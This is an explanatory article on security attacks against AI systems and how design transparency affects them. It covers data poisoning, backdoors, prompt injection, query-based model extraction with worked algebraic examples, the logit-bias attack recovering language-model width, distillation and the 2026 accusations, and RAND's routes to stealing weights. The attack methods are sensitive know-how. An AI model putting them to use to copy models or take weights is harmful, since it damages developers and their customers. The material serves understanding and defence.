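# Cyber Security Risks Specific to AI Systems, and How Design Transparency Affects Them

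## What makes attacks on AI systems different from ordinary cyber attacks?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, so attackers can break into it in the same ways as any other program. Most AI systems today also learn their behaviour from data, which makes other attacks possible. An attacker can copy such a system by using its answers, corrupt it through the data it learns from, or manipulate it with carefully chosen inputs, often without finding a mistake in the code. Researchers call the study of these attacks *adversarial machine learning*. *Design transparency* is how much of a system's structure, training data, training method, defences and test results its developer discloses, and to whom. It partly determines what an attacker can achieve and what a defender can check.

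### How a model is trained, stored and served

*Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes machine learning as a type of AI in which computers find patterns in data without explicit programming. Instead of writing a spam filter's rules by hand, for example, a programmer collects many emails, labels each one as spam or not, and runs a training algorithm on them. The result is a *model*, which has two parts. The *architecture* is its structure, which in a neural network means the number, size and type of its layers. The *weights* are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

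Training is a search for weights that keep the model's errors small. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; w) is the model's answer, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer departs from the label. Nobody chooses w by hand. The examples determine it, so a person who controls some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) can influence how the finished model behaves.

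Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The developer first trains a base model on a vast amount of internet text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then fine-tunes that model on a small set of good answers, and finally rewards it for the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

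The finished model is one or more files. Its developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an *open-weight* model, or keep them on its own servers and let outsiders send inputs and receive outputs through an *API* (application programming interface). Other companies then build on the model by fine-tuning it further, giving it standing instructions, connecting it to their documents, or letting it operate software tools.

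Attackers can reach the model at each of these stages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no single entity controls all the training data for most large models. The data repositories are lists of labels and links to other people's servers, so whoever controls one of those servers can change what the model learns (*data poisoning*). While the model is in storage, an intruder can copy or replace its weights. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an NCSC blog post of August 2023, Martin R warned that Pickle, a common format for saving models, lets a file run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. Once the model is answering queries, an attacker can rebuild it from its outputs (*model extraction*) or work out what was in its training data. An attacker can also slightly alter an input so that the model gets it wrong (an *adversarial example*), or plant text in a document so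 that a language model treats the text as an instruction (*prompt injection*).

In generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot may control only the application, and it inherits any flaws introduced in the earlier steps.

### What attackers are after

Software with machine-learning components has additional assets to protect. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on such software, lists training data, the data the model works on, prompts, usage records and the models themselves. The harms still fall into the three categories security engineers use for other software: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

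*Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret. Researchers at UC Berkeley breached it by querying commercial translation services and using the results to build a model that translated almost as well. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a UK government risk assessment from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes this attack among its 23 cases. *Integrity* means that the system does its job correctly. An attacker violates it by altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system misreads it as a speed-limit sign. *Availability* means that people can use the system when they need it. In an energy-latency attack, someone with only an ordinary user's access threatens availability by sending inputs that force a neural network to do far more computation than usual.

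Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where older taxonomies use "confidentiality", and the term covers the secrets of both the model and its training data. For generative AI, they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse. An attacker who uses prompts to get past a chatbot's restrictions makes a working system serve a purpose its owner tried to rule out, without stealing anything or taking the service offline.

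### Which weaknesses are specific to AI

In the UK assessment, Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University classified a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because machine learning is involved, and as a software weakness if it comes from the underlying software and would persist without any AI. They counted a weakness that arises with either as both.

Ordinary software flaws can have consequences peculiar to AI. Weak authentication, for example, was a problem long before machine learning, and the assessment labels it "Software". In 2020 a misconfigured code repository at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, let any outsider create an account and find keys to the company's cloud storage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observes that an intruder who reaches training data in this way could make the deployed model misidentify people.

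The assessment labels model stealing "AI" and remarks that insecure storage or weak access controls can make it easier. That remark deserves more weight. Rebuilding a model from its answers is possible only because another model can learn its behaviour, but copying the weights from a badly protected server is file theft, which is a software problem by the assessment's own rule.

The collection and labelling of data, where poisoning happens, is categorised as "AI/Software". This seems right. Breaking into a database and changing records is an old crime, but the effect is different when the records are training data. Changing a row in a payroll table produces one wrong payslip, whereas changing rows in a training set alters how the model treats new inputs because, as the NCSC explains, data and its labels determine the model's logic.

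The assessors did not always follow their own rule. They list insider threats under "AI" alone, although any organisation can have dishonest employees. They list inadequate checking of inputs twice, under "Software", where an attacker slips commands into a database query, and under "AI", where an attacker slips commands into a language model. The double entry is correct because the two problems need different remedies. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, but according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a language model inherently does not distinguish between them, and current defences try to add that distinction on top.

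The assessment also evaluates each weakness by itself, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one. In 2020, a team at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, set out to fool a commercial face-identification service by combining standard intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts, with steps aimed at the machine-learning model. A newer NCSC framework takes a similarly combined approach to defence, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*: standard security controls remain the foundation, but weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated protections that are not yet mature or widely deployed.

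### NIST's four dimensions

The UK rule sorts weaknesses by origin but doesn't cover what an attacker must do, have or know to exploit them. The NIST taxonomy is more useful for that. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along four dimensions. The table applies these to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a face-recognition model with a backdoor might accept anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses.

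| Dimension | Possible values | The backdoor in the glasses example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of learning | Training or deployment | Planted in training, used in deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity or privacy; for generative AI, also misuse | Integrity |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, of the model, of source code or of inputs at deployment; query access; limits on control of labels | Control of some training images, and later of what the camera sees |
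| Attacker's knowledge | From nothing about the design to everything | Varies |

Some attackers can add training examples but cannot control how other people label them. Attacks that work within this limit are called clean-label attacks. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of data in both training and deployment. Attackers can also target a model by editing its training code, particularly when its owner has outsourced the training.

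Model extraction is a privacy attack on a deployed model, and the attacker needs only query access. This makes it hard to prevent, because a company that sells answers through an API has to let its customers query the model. The company can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

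### Why most defences come without proof

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a cipher is secure. With a one-time pad, the standard example, an eavesdropper learns nothing about what the message says, even with unlimited computing power, if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Most everyday encryption offers a weaker guarantee because it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, but that assumption is explicit and people have tested it for decades.

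Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to the one-time pad's. Developers therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues say that defences often look powerful when published but soon fail against attacks their inventors did not foresee. They want researchers who propose a defence to try hard to break it themselves, but concede that this is slow and difficult.

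Some of the existing theory is discouraging. According to one result, if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Safety training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not show how to find such a prompt or how long the search would take, and testing before release can still make the search require more effort than most attackers will make. Some protections can also be proved. Differential privacy, a method of training with added noise, guarantees a limit on what anyone can learn about a single record in the training data, though it does not guarantee that the model can't be copied.

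### Levels of access

The knowledge dimension matters most for transparency, and it has its own vocabulary.

- *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. Any customer of a hosted chatbot has it.
- *White-box access* is full knowledge of the model, including its weights and internal computations. It lets an attacker calculate which change to an input will do the most damage.
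- *Grey-box access* is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested this case on one of their firm's own malware detectors. They knew which features of a file the detector used but had no white-box access to the model, and most of their altered malware files escaped detection.

Security researchers often assume white-box access, even where a real attacker would be unlikely to have it, to test how a defence performs in the worst case. They use *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, for the same reason. An attacker's level of access can also change. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a continually updated catalogue of attack techniques, lists gaining access to a model as a separate tactic, and an attacker who starts with black-box access can get close to white-box access by extracting the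 model.

Auditors have borrowed these terms and changed them slightly. For Vassilev and colleagues, white-box knowledge includes the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the data counts as grey-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights and internal computations, with the ability to fine-tune the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore has grey-box access in NIST's terms and white-box access in an auditor's. The auditors' usage is clearer for discussing disclosure because it separates having a model from knowing how it was developed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses a separate term for the second, *outside-the-box access*,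 which covers information about a system's development and deployment, such as documents, data, code and internal test results.

### Three meanings of "lack of transparency"

People who call an AI system opaque may have quite different complaints in mind.

One difficulty in securing AI systems is that developers often do not disclose the design. Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources. According to Tech Monitor, the NCSC has also raised the concern that vulnerabilities are hard to spot without open information about training data and methods.

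Developers can disclose a model's design without giving outsiders access to the model itself, or give access without full disclosure. In 2019, OpenAI published a technical account of its language model GPT-2 and released a smaller version, but withheld the full model because it considered it too easy to abuse. Outsiders had much of the design but not the full model's weights, and researchers at Brown University used the published information to build a replica before the full release. With many open-weight models, anyone can run the model, but its training data remains unpublished.

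The last complaint is that nobody, including the developer, can read a model's weights the way they can read well-written source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes Kate S, who leads data science research at the NCSC, as saying that defenders test and fix software by understanding how its components work, and that this understanding is hard to get with machine learning. The same difficulty limits what an organisation gains by downloading a model to inspect it, since it may be unable to find a vulnerability in the weights as it could in open-source code. *Interpretability* is how far people can work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does.

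Each complaint calls for a different remedy. A developer can fix non-disclosure by publishing the missing information, and can grant access by releasing the weights or letting chosen outsiders examine them. Making the weights readable requires research. A regulator can order a company to hand over its documents, but cannot get an explanation of the weights if the company does not have one.

### Who needs to know

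Different groups need different parts of a system's design information. The developer needs records of its data and model versions so that it can return to a clean copy after a poisoning attack. An organisation that deploys someone else's model needs to know what went into it, or it cannot tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product. Auditors need enough access to test a developer's claims; *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Regulators need evidence that a company has met its obligations. Members of the public may want to know what a system does with their data, or why it rejected their loan application.

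The NCSC warns that publishing too much about a model's performance, architecture or training data can help attackers with reconnaissance, which is often the first stage of an attack. Sharing such details also benefits the people who build and defend these systems. In the NCSC's example, a company reveals which open-source model it has fine-tuned for its product. An attacker can download that model, use it as a *surrogate* (a stand-in for the system they cannot see), prepare an attack on it in private, and then try the attack on the company.

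## How can a model be copied through its own answers?

An attacker who cannot download a surrogate may be able to build one from the target model's answers. Querying a model produces pairs of inputs and outputs, which carry information about its weights. At best, the attacker recovers the exact weights. A less successful attack reveals only a fact about the design, such as the width of the layers. The attacker can also train a different model to give similar answers, without recovering the weights. The public disputes of 2026 concern this last kind of copying.

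### Solving for the weights of a small model

By 2016 Amazon, Google and other companies were letting customers train models on their servers and query them for a fee. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a customer could often work out such a model's weights by algebra. Their simplest target was a logistic regression, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. It takes d numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p:

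p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β))

Anyone can reverse the conversion by computing ln(p/(1−p)), which gives the total inside the brackets. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. There are d weights and one constant, so d+1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a lender's model has d = 2 and uses the secret values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs.

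| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the lender's model and can run it for free. Any three inputs would have worked, as long as they did not lie on one straight line.

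Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a range of public data sets and recovered every model, using 41 queries on average and at most 113. At Google's prices, that cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs, not on how much data the owner collected, so copying a model can cost little even if training it was expensive. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services of Amazon and BigML. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

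Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations can't be solved directly. The attacker starts with a guess and adjusts the copy's weights until it returns the same probabilities as the target. For a small network with 2,225 unknown weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists knowledge of the architecture as a requirement for these equation-solving attacks, since the attacker can't write the equations without it. Keeping the architecture secret therefore slows the attacker, but it may not do so for long. Tramèr and colleagues queried Amazon's service and worked out which type of model it used, though this was only partly documented.

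Returning only the label ("repay" or "default") and keeping the probability private makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. For a model that previously took 41 queries to copy, that would be at most about 4,100, which an attacker could send without much difficulty.

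### Reading the width of a language model

Earlier methods for recovering a model's exact weights do not carry over directly to large language models, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Those methods change an input slightly and measure how the output changes, but a language model takes whole tokens, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Language models are also far larger, return rounded numbers, and contain components the older attacks cannot handle. Carlini and colleagues instead started at the output end and attacked the last layer.

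To choose its next token, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, producing one score (a *logit*) per token. The model then turns the scores into probabilities. The number h, called the model's width, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For example, versions of Meta's LLaMA model had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

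A toy model with five words and h = 2 shows why this gap reveals the width. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ran | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

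The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. Column C equals column B minus column A, so the third prompt adds nothing new. A fourth prompt would add nothing either, because every column is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Only two of the columns are independent, so h = 2.

In general, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the collected score vectors. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the number of columns in its first factor. W has h columns, so rank(Q) ≤ h. The two are equal whenever W and H both have rank h, which Carlini and colleagues found to be true of all the larger models they tested. To find h, the attacker must send more than h prompts, and the vocabulary must be larger than h. If the toy model had been five numbers wide, its five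 words could have shown only that h was at least five.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. The attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the published width of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

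The same scores reveal most of the last layer. In the toy example, columns A and B side by side equal W multiplied by an unknown 2×2 matrix, so the attacker knows W except for an unknown mixing of its columns. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how to reduce this mixing to a rotation when the model rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, as many models do. No query can reveal the rotation, because rotating W and the hidden vectors together leaves every score unchanged.

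### What the attack cost, and what OpenAI and Google did about it

Commercial APIs did not return raw scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a *logit bias*, a number that raises or lowers the score of any token they choose. Developers use it to constrain a model's output. Carlini and colleagues used it to raise four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token the model already favoured. They read the five log-probabilities, subtracted the bias they had added, and learned how the four tokens' original scores compared with the favoured token's. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave a full column of Q.

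OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths it produced.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

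Carlini and colleagues concede that learning this layer has no immediate practical consequences. Its width hints at the model's total size, which companies prefer to hide from competitors, but nobody can run the last layer by itself. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. Khilar suggests that no method can recover the exact weights of those layers. In a small artificial network, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer without altering any output. The proportion is high because he built the network so that its inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions, and it will differ in real models. An attacker also doesn't need weights that never affect an output, so his argument is stronger against making an exact copy than against making one that works.

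OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same query, so one option was to forbid the combination. The restrictions came in unevenly. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described an OpenAI API that offered both logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. According to company documents cited in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), GPT-5's API and Anthropic's APIs return no probabilities, while Microsoft's Azure service returns the top five and OpenAI's general chat interface the top twenty.

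### Estimates that survive the restrictions

According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers had by 2026 withdrawn logit bias and returned at most one log-probability, that of the token the model chose. The paper's method for finding the width despite these limits, NightVision, sends the same prompt repeatedly with the randomness turned up, so that the model picks different tokens and the provider returns a log-probability for each. It does this for many prompts and keeps only the tokens that appeared for nearly all of them. This leaves a table without gaps, to which the method applies the rank argument. Strings of unusual characters make the best prompts because the next token is hard to predict, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

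NightVision's width estimates for 32 open models, whose true widths are public, were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%. NightVision also measures how long a model takes to produce its first token. It uses this time, which grows with the number and width of the layers, to estimate depth and total size. Those estimates were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion weights.

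This is a much weaker attack than the one it replaces. It needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million, that would cost $200,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues paid $200 for an exact answer. It also needs that single log-probability, so the rank step fails if an API returns only text. Other methods can still guess a model's size from text. Ellis and colleagues describe one by Li (2026), which asks a model for obscure facts it could only have memorised and compares its score with those of open models of known size.

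Adding noise to the scores protects the weights better than it protects the width. Khilar added random errors to his artificial network's scores and still found the correct width at every noise level he tried, even when the errors were as large as typical scores, but his copy of the last layer got steadily worse as the errors grew. Carlini and colleagues proposed misleading the attacker about the width instead. They padded GPT-2 Small's last layer with meaningless extra columns, which made the model appear to be 1,024 numbers wide when it was 768.

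### How distillation works

*Distillation* is training one model (the *student*) on the outputs of another (the *teacher*). It gets a competitor who wants a model that writes good code much closer to that goal than learning the width of someone else's model would.

1. The developer decides which skills the student should gain and assembles many prompts that call for them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, including any reasoning the teacher writes out on the way.
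3. It throws away poor answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

The last step is ordinary training. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's weights w change so as to reduce

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; w)

where q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the kind of loss a developer would use with answers written by people. Only the author of the answers has changed.

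The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the scores they receive. The teacher can score the answers or write the exercises.

This requires only the teacher's text output, not logit bias, log-probabilities or any knowledge of its architecture. The student may have a quite different design. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to another company whose terms forbid it.

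It is hard to know how much ability a student gains from its teacher. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have reproduced performance like that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with minimal resources. This is weak evidence about how well the much stronger models of 2026 can be copied. A student learns from the answers it sees, so it may do well on tasks like those in the prompts and poorly on others. It also starts with abilities of its own, so to isolate the teacher's contribution, a developer would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model whose training data they have not seen.

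### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude against its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

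Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers got around this by buying from resellers, who spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account as Anthropic closed it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The prompts concentrated on coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and other prompts had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

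The US government took up the complaint in April. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published the most detailed official accusation, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation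 is the core of their development strategy. China has rejected the accusations.

### How good is the evidence?

The case that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and it bases its identification of the three companies on matching network addresses, request data that led to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check them. The accused companies are also its competitors, and the same post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic already supported. Neither point makes the account false, and an invented account would probably have attributed more than 1% of the traffic to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

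The advisory may not settle the matter. Its section on DeepSeek lists the models, dates and skills involved without the records behind them, and the dates conflict. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025, so the claim as written cannot be true of the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given too short a period.

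The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot allegedly distilled. OpenAI has published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a fraudulent account. This suggests that the list records which models a company used, without always separating forbidden use from permitted use.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that the advisory also describes warning signs and maps the companies' techniques to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. These details can help providers recognise distillation, but they are not evidence of who was responsible. The agencies and Anthropic agree about three companies, but this is independent confirmation only if the agencies did not rely on Anthropic's records.

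The counts of exchanges and tokens fall well short of proving that distillation forms the core of the Chinese companies' work. Distilled answers suit the fine-tuning stage of training, where a modest number can matter a great deal, so the count alone doesn't establish the size of the effect. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model shows that it valued the answers, but not how much they improved its own model.

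The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Ten billion tokens at an illustrative $15 per million would cost $150,000, less than 3% of DeepSeek's figure. The objection is strong only if the missing cost is what American companies spent to create the models that produced the data. That is a fair complaint about free-riding, though no company's training budget includes what others paid for the work it builds on.

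Companies outside China also use distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. In ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, the commentator Qian says that beliefs about Chinese copying are shaping American policy "[w]hether fully substantiated or not". Policymakers have responded before public evidence has settled the most important question, how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models.

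### Can a provider stop it?

A provider can try to identify distillers or make its answers less useful to them. The first approach begins with limits on how much each account may use, but distillers can stay under those limits by spreading their queries over many accounts. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

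Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the advisory's warning signs, which include use around the clock, new subscriptions that hit their maximum at once, and groups of accounts that act in concert. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and for thousands of variations on one prompt. This seems to work to some extent, since Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but 13 million exchanges had already gone through. A distiller who learns the warning signs can also add pauses and vary the prompts. The agencies want providers to check customers' identities more closely and share data about suspicious traffic. Both steps would make large networks of accounts more expensive to run, but companies would also hold and exchange more information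 about ordinary customers. Carlini and colleagues raised this privacy concern when they considered pooling users' queries to catch weight-stealing.

A provider can withhold some of the best training material by showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Some models write out their steps before they answer, and a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. Distillers respond by asking for the reasoning in another form, as DeepSeek's prompts did, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from what it could see. Such reconstructions may differ from the steps the model actually took, but plausible steps that lead to a right answer can still be good training material. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of a way to check how the model reached its answer.

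Watermarks can help a provider show that its model was copied, but they do not prevent copying. The provider makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice, and a student model trained on enough of its answers may pick up the same pattern. Paraphrasing the answers before training can weaken it. If the pattern turned up in a rival's model, the provider could let an independent laboratory confirm it, which would be stronger evidence than another assurance that the records exist. Zhao and colleagues list watermarking among the main families of defence, and they stress that protecting a model without making it less useful remains an unsolved problem.

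The agencies' most troubling recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security reports that a provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, reach the correct result by different routes, or quietly send the customer to a weaker model. The agencies also mention adding controlled noise to outputs, which makes them somewhat less accurate. The main harm is to honest customers, some of whom will be wrongly suspected. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of those who get worse answers have done nothing wrong and aren't told about the change.

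Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers. Testing a model systematically means sending thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, often by script, which looks very much like distillation. If the provider responded by degrading the model's answers, the researchers would publish results about a system that other customers never use. The agencies seem aware of this danger, since they say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. But a provider can inform only the evaluators it knows about, and many independent researchers use ordinary accounts. Distillers may be better able than these researchers to notice the change. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect this kind of countermeasure, and a company that finds its answers getting worse can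 move to another account.

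## How can a model's weights be taken directly?

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas a student model trained on its answers is an imitation of uncertain quality. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains that the weights hold the result of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

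The owner of a model cannot undo the theft of its weights. The stolen copy keeps working, and the owner cannot monitor its use or refuse requests made to it. The owner also cannot keep the weights locked away, because they must be loaded onto machines to serve customers. Developers also load them for research and for their own staff, and some let other organisations run the model on those organisations' premises.

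### Why the size of the file helps

A weight file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send the file out depends on the speed of the connection.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
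| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The text a model produces is much smaller than its weights. A token takes about four bytes, so a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 0.3 megabits per second. Its owner could cap the outgoing connection at one megabit per second without slowing the service, and a thief would then need half a year to send the weights through it.

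Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed considered such caps extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and harmful. Their value probably depends on the service. A thief who takes a different part of the file from each of 100 capped servers can copy all of it in less than two days. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts that time by three-quarters, though it reduces the model's quality somewhat. A cap that suits text would cripple a service that produces video. Small models gain little protection, since a three-gigabyte model with 1.5 billion weights passes through the one-megabit connection in under seven hours.

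A model's design is harder to keep secret than its weights, because an engineer can memorize the architecture without copying any files, and many employees need to know it.

### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and groups them into nine categories. Most have already worked against other kinds of computer system.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw before the victim fixes it |
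| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | Breaking the encryption behind the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Corrupting machine-learning software; extraction and distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps; measuring a machine's emissions |
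| Physical access | Planting a rigged USB cable, which costs about $180; armed break-in |
| Supply chain | Compromising a vendor's equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, or getting an accomplice hired |

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

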